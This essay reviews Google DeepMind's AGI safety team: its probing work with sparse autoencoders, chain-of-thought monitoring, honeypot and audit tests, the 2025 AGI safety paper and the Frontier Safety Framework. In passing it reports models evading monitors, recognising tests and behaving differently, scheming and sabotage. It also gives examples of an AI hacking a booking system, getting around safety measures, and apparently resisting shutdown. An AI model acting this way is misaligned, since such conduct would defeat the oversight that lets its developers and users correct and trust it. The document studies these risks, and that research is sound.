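The team's interpretability research changed direction more abruptly. In 2024 most of it was on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, and people can rarely interpret a single number on its own. An SAE learns to rebuild each list by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can recognise.

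The team had designed two new kinds of SAE and rated them mainly on how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. That doesn't show whether SAEs are useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a practical task in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already be useful for something simpler.

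The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. The team compared SAE-based probes with an ordinary "dense" linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE probes could use only one feature or a small set of them. The team expected them to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

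They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples came from different sources and included new kinds of disguise. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a nasty piece of text.

The dense probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features could, and they also handled new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

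The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. Their scores fell very little on familiar prompts but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE seemed to discard information that mattered.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and other flaws before running the comparison. That also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the final scores somewhat understate what SAEs contributed. The team thought it could probably have found the flaws by other means, given more time.

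### The decision and the replies

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority and study other topics, such as how two versions of a model differ. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the decision on their own. Other groups had also had poor results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the few successes were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. Smith and colleagues speculated that the whole field had put too much effort into SAEs.

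The team said they might return to SAEs and that others should keep working on them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix. They advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between accuracy and number of features, which the team itself had been working on a year earlier.

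One commenter thought the test was unfair because the researchers had trained the probe to find a human idea of harmful intent, whereas an SAE is meant to find whatever concepts the model uses. If the model's concept is slightly different, an SAE could capture it accurately and still score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in the post, saying they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. The dense probe's score was also nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have matched it.

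The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed about what had failed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that cope better with new situations. Marks therefore saw the experiment as evidence more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team's interpretability work, replied that the decision rested on many disappointments taken together. Nanda would have been happy with SAEs that came close, but thought such a clear gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda added that the team disagreed about how much weight this one experiment deserved. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, was closer than Nanda to Marks's position and had become less hopeful about interpretability more broadly.

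Marks also thought interpretability would be most valuable where researchers can't collect examples that isolate the behaviour they are worried about. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model reporting what it thinks is true from one reporting what it expects people to believe. A linear probe needs labelled examples of both. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often face this problem if they made a serious effort to create the data. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because examples of harmful prompts are easy to get.

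### Towards production models

By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into Google's products. That work included the simple probes that had beaten the SAEs. The 2025 post had suggested that probes could monitor models with little compute, and the team has since helped build them into Gemini's safeguards against misuse. The interpretability researchers now choose a practical problem first and measure progress on tasks that stand in for it. They also investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm. When one model seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown, they traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

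Shah and Farquhar believe this change of strategy "significantly influenced" interpretability research elsewhere. They offer no measurement of that influence, and other groups were reporting similar problems with SAEs at the same time.

The new Deep Alignment area departs more clearly from the team's past work. The team used to look for alignment methods that might work even for superintelligent systems, and avoided Gemini's immediate problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In 2024, a reader asked why the team didn't concentrate on safety methods that people could test right away. A team member guessed that working only on such methods would slow its research about tenfold, but said this might change as models became more capable.

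Deep Alignment researchers now work with the Gemini teams on such methods. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons. Progress on today's models should carry over to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Some choices made now may also shape later systems. And if AI soon starts to drive its own development, a near-future Gemini may be the model that does it, so it needs to be aligned. The argument depends mostly on the first reason, which is an assumption about systems that nobody has built.

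The team has published some of this work, including one study of how supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) affects Gemini's safety and another of why simply filtering those examples often fails.

### Reasoning in readable text

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Shah and Farquhar, the prevailing opinion a couple of years earlier was that chains of thought were useless for safety because they were often unfaithful, meaning that they didn't show how the model had really reached its answer.

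The team replied that unfaithfulness mostly shows up on easy tasks. A model can answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may have no effect on the answer. On a hard enough task, it has to work through the steps in text, so the text must contain information about how it reached the answer. Many of the most worrying things a misaligned model might do, such as planning a complicated sabotage, would be this hard. The team tested the argument and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed the chain of thought to do the task.

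Shah and Farquhar discuss two gaps in the argument. First, it shows only that the information is in the text, not that people can understand it. At present they usually can, because models learn from human writing, but training could change this. Second, the argument depends on how the model works. A model that can do long reasoning internally doesn't have to write as much of it down, so the team devised a measure of how much reasoning a given design can do without writing it down. The issue has become more pressing since the summary. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, according to the newsletter *anthropic has some alignment problems*.

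Shah and Farquhar's impression is that their work "meaningfully moved the field" towards valuing the chain of thought and led to a tentative consensus among companies. The team published the argument and the tests, but it wrote the best-known paper on the subject with many other organisations, so its share of the credit is hard to judge. The team also works on monitoring AI agents and on control, which means safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned.

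### Tests that are either important or tractable

Shah and Farquhar are least optimistic about testing whether a model is aligned. They write that a project in this area is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Researchers can readily build automated audits, in which one AI puts another through many invented situations, but it is unclear whether they can learn much about existential risk this way. A test that could catch a model pretending to be aligned would be hugely important, but the team doesn't know how to make one. One difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

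The team's "honeypot" tests give a model a chance to commit sabotage in situations taken from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests. Shah and Farquhar guess that these tests would miss a very competent schemer but might catch an early, clumsier one. The team also adapted an existing auditing tool to look for sabotage and made the tool's scenarios more realistic.

A model can behave worse when it recognises a test. The team thought Gemini had done so because it interpreted the tests as measures of strategic skill.

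## How do the posts differ from the blog on the same subjects?

The team's Forum posts and the company blog overlap closely enough for a text-by-text comparison on three subjects: a 2025 paper on AGI safety, the Frontier Safety Framework, and sparse autoencoders.

### The 2025 paper on AGI safety

The rethink that the team announced in 2024 led to a long paper with 30 authors. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want to prevent "severe harm", by which they mean incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They sort the risks by who or what is at fault:

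- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without knowing it. One running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one of them is to blame.

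The paper is mostly about misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, and think structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily create. To prevent misuse, they would test models for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to those capabilities and protect the weights from theft. To address misalignment, they want developers to train the model to pursue the right goals, but also to treat it as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case the training fails.

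The team finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so it favours methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training. It also assumes that capabilities won't leap ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research, which lets it test its methods on each generation of models and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. If capabilities do leap ahead, the plan loses much of its protection.

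The company announced the paper on its blog on 2 April 2025. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) begin by saying that AGI could arrive within the coming years. They then spend two paragraphs on what it could do for medicine, education, the economy and the climate before writing that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". The four people who signed the post, Dragan, Shah, Four Flynn and Shane Legg, also co-wrote the paper.

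The Forum post is mostly a copy of the paper's extended abstract. It also mentions benefits first, but turns to the risks in the same sentence.

The team describes the danger as "severe harm" in both posts ("severe harms" on the blog), but defines the term only in the Forum post. Neither post contains "existential risk", the phrase the team uses to introduce itself in its 2024 and 2026 summaries. Severe harm is broader because it also covers disasters from which humanity would recover. The team chose the milder term for a technical paper and kept it for the Forum, so it can't have chosen it just to suit the blog's readers.

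The blog and the paper differ more in their examples of misalignment. On the blog, an AI asked to buy cinema tickets hacks the booking system to get seats that other people have already taken. In the paper, an AI confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. The blog also covers deception. Dragan and colleagues describe an AI that realises its goals conflict with its instructions and tries to get around the safety measures.

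The authors are also franker about limits in the Forum post. They call their approach exploratory and technical work "only half of the picture", with governance at least as important. They write that interpretability is still "quite nascent" and doesn't yet allow the uses they hope for. On the blog, Dragan and colleagues call the approach "systematic and comprehensive" and say the company does "extensive research in interpretability". They acknowledge that many challenges remain open, but don't say which parts of the plan are weakest.

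### What the replies added

One Forum reader liked the plan but thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderately costly measures than on having good plans. The reader thought the same of Anthropic, a rival company.

A longer exchange was about debate, which the blog post mentions only in passing as a way for AI systems to give feedback on their own answers. A reader couldn't see how debate would work, because it seemed to need debaters that already wanted to find the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that it needs only debaters that want to win, in a game designed so that honesty wins. The author cautioned that the theorems often show that honesty is always a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. The author also said that the strategies models learn in training clearly differ from those the theory predicts.

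The reader then asked about the judge, and the author agreed that it has to want the truth, which is reasonable to assume of a person. For an AI judge, one proposal in the paper is to use the previous generation of AI, once developers have aligned it. The reader expected each generation to be at best as well aligned as the one before. The author thought alignment could get better or worse, because a stronger model is also better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on those.

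The reader also asked whether an AI agent would have to stop mid-task for a debate. The author said no, and expected debates about systems already in use to serve as audits afterwards. This is a significant limit, since an audit can reveal a harmful action but can't prevent it. The two ended up disagreeing about whether RLHF works even on today's models. None of this is on the blog, and the author discussed it on the Forum only after somebody asked.

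### The Frontier Safety Framework

Under the framework, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in causing severe harm. An early example was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The company regularly tests its models, aiming to get a warning before one reaches such a level, and then decides on safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by people with access to it.

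Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the first version on the blog on 17 May 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They begin with the company's record of pushing the boundaries of AI and with AI's promise for climate change, drug discovery and the economy. They describe the dangers as "severe" but beyond the reach of current models. They call the framework "exploratory" and say the company would "aim" to implement it fully by early 2025. They acknowledge that safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access, and say the company would weigh this against the risks.

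Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, published a critique within days. The framework document often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and Stein-Perlman thought most of it was too vague to commit to anyway. It gave a rough schedule for tests but didn't connect their results to particular safeguards. On the blog, Dragan, King and Dafoe use the word "commit" about Google's AI Principles, a general statement of company values. They end by presenting the framework as a way to keep meeting "these commitments", which could lead a quick reader to think the framework itself contains commitments.

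Stein-Perlman approved of the tests themselves and was glad to read about them on the company blog, not just in a paper by the safety team. Stein-Perlman had heard that the team had better and more detailed plans, and hoped the company itself would publish them. A franker Forum post wouldn't have met that request, because it wouldn't have been a statement from the company.

The team conceded in its August 2024 summary that there were no commitments, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to change. It argued that what mattered in the end was whether the company did the work, and said it had tested Gemini 1.5 thoroughly enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. The early state of the science is a good reason to keep the thresholds open to revision, but a weaker one for making no commitments, since the company could have committed to running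 the tests on schedule, as Stein-Perlman pointed out.

Later versions dealt with some of the complaints:

| Complaint in May 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Test results don't lead to particular safeguards | From version 2 (February 2025), the company recommends a security level for each threshold. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, a company body must approve a written safety case before general release. |
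| It is unclear whether the rules cover use inside the company | From version 3 (September 2025), the company also reviews large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. |
| The company says little about AI acting against people | Version 2 has a section on deceptive alignment. Version 3.1 (April 2026) has a threshold for models that might be able to undermine human control. |
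| Outsiders can't hold the company to account | In version 3.1, the company may still involve outsiders only "as needed". |

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) leaves the company a lot of discretion, including the right to change its approach. When the company judges whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release, it may also consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case one more release adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could justify its own release by pointing to the others.

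The blog post on version 3 of the framework is less cautious than the document it announces. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) use "exploratory" only for the previous version's approach to misalignment. The misalignment thresholds in the new document are still "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and it has no criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Flynn and colleagues are right that the company had added real procedures for models that could accelerate AI research. Both texts come from the company, so this is not a difference between the blog and the Forum.

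The team's own account isn't much more critical than the blog's. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes version 2's treatment of deceptive alignment as "industry leading" and credits Shah as one of five people who developed that version. In their 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that version 2 "substantially strengthened" the framework and that, with it, their company became the first to include a section on misalignment. They don't mention the discretion that remains or the lack of outside accountability.

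In an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the new thresholds for less extreme harm and the stricter security. But the reviewer found the governance section thin, with nothing about who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Independent outside testing does now take place, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on it as well as on the company's own assessments.

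### Sparse autoencoders

In July 2024 the two sites differed little. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced more than 400 free SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, which researchers could use as a "microscope". The company hoped they would lead to better safeguards against invented facts and deception by AI agents. The interpretability team signed the post, which credited Shah and Dragan as advisers. Three weeks later the team was just as enthusiastic in its Forum summary, saying it hoped the release would make Gemma 2 the standard choice for outside interpretability research.

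By the next release, the team had made basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues didn't expect SAEs, or related tools such as transcoders, to be a "gamechanger" soon, and thought they might never be. In December 2025, the interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* its move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

Later that month the company released a much larger set of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the blog post, calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, as far as the company knows. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the tools. According to the post, they let researchers see what models are "thinking about" and could help trace risks across a model's entire "brain". The company mentions that a new training method fixes certain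 flaws in the first version, but not that its own researchers had given SAE research a lower priority.

In the opening summary of *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its announcement for researchers, the team writes that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hopes the release will still be useful to the community. Most of the rest of the announcement is practical advice on which of the many SAEs to choose.

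The release is consistent with the decision, which concerned research to improve SAEs, not their use. Outsiders were still using them. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give a "surge of recent work" with SAEs as their reason for the release. Training SAEs is also expensive, and a large company can pay for it once for everybody. Smith and colleagues had even picked out the new training method as a hopeful sign.

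The blog post reports that Google DeepMind had made its biggest investment yet in SAEs, but leaves out that the people who built them now expected less from them, which the team wrote in its own announcement. The post isn't false, but a researcher deciding whether to spend a year on SAEs would want to know about the lower expectations.

### Who can stop a project?

In the comments on the 2022 survey, a reader asked whether DeepMind's safety team had real power to reject AI projects. Krakovna replied that it could make recommendations and contribute to decisions but couldn't shut projects down, and she confirmed that it had no binding power. She thought that building a safety-minded culture and good relationships with decision-makers could achieve a lot. She also thought complete control was impossible, because people who wanted to run a project could leave and start their own company.

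The blog's account is from April 2025, more than two and a half years later, and concerns different bodies. Dragan, Shah, Flynn and Legg write that Legg's AGI Safety Council analyses risks and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chairs with Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer. Together the councils evaluate research and projects against the AI Principles and advise the teams that carry them out. As the post describes it, this sounds more formal than Krakovna's relationships with decision-makers, but it is still advice. Dragan and her co-authors don't say that either council can stop a project.

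The safety reviews in version 2 of the framework are stronger than that, since a model that reaches a misuse threshold can't go on general release without approval. But the approval comes from an unnamed "corporate governance body", and it is required for releasing a model, not for starting or continuing a project. Neither Google DeepMind nor the team has said whether the team's powers have changed since 2022. Shah said in the December 2025 interview that the harder problem is getting safety work implemented inside the company, which suggests that persuasion still matters a great deal.

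### Is the Forum candid and the blog promotional?

The SAE announcements fit that description best. The rest of the evidence is more mixed, partly because many of the same people write both kinds of post. This was still true in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026), who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote about a new model's safety on Google's main blog in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

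The team also uses the Forum to promote itself and recruit. In the 2024 summary it described its tests for dangerous capabilities as the broadest published so far, and took pride in "setting the bar on transparency" about them. In *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, the Forum's collection of posts by the interpretability team, a job advertisement comes right before the negative results on SAEs. Reporting failures frankly can help with recruitment, since it can attract researchers who value frankness.

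The blog isn't always upbeat either, and at least one of its admissions is as serious as most of those on the Forum. In the February 2025 post on the framework, the company proposed automated monitoring to catch models that reason about undermining human control. It added that it didn't expect this monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at such reasoning, and that it didn't yet have a solution for that case.

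These comparisons aren't a systematic sample. The company chose to publicise all three subjects, so the comparisons can't show how often the team's Forum posts discuss problems that the company never mentions on its blog.
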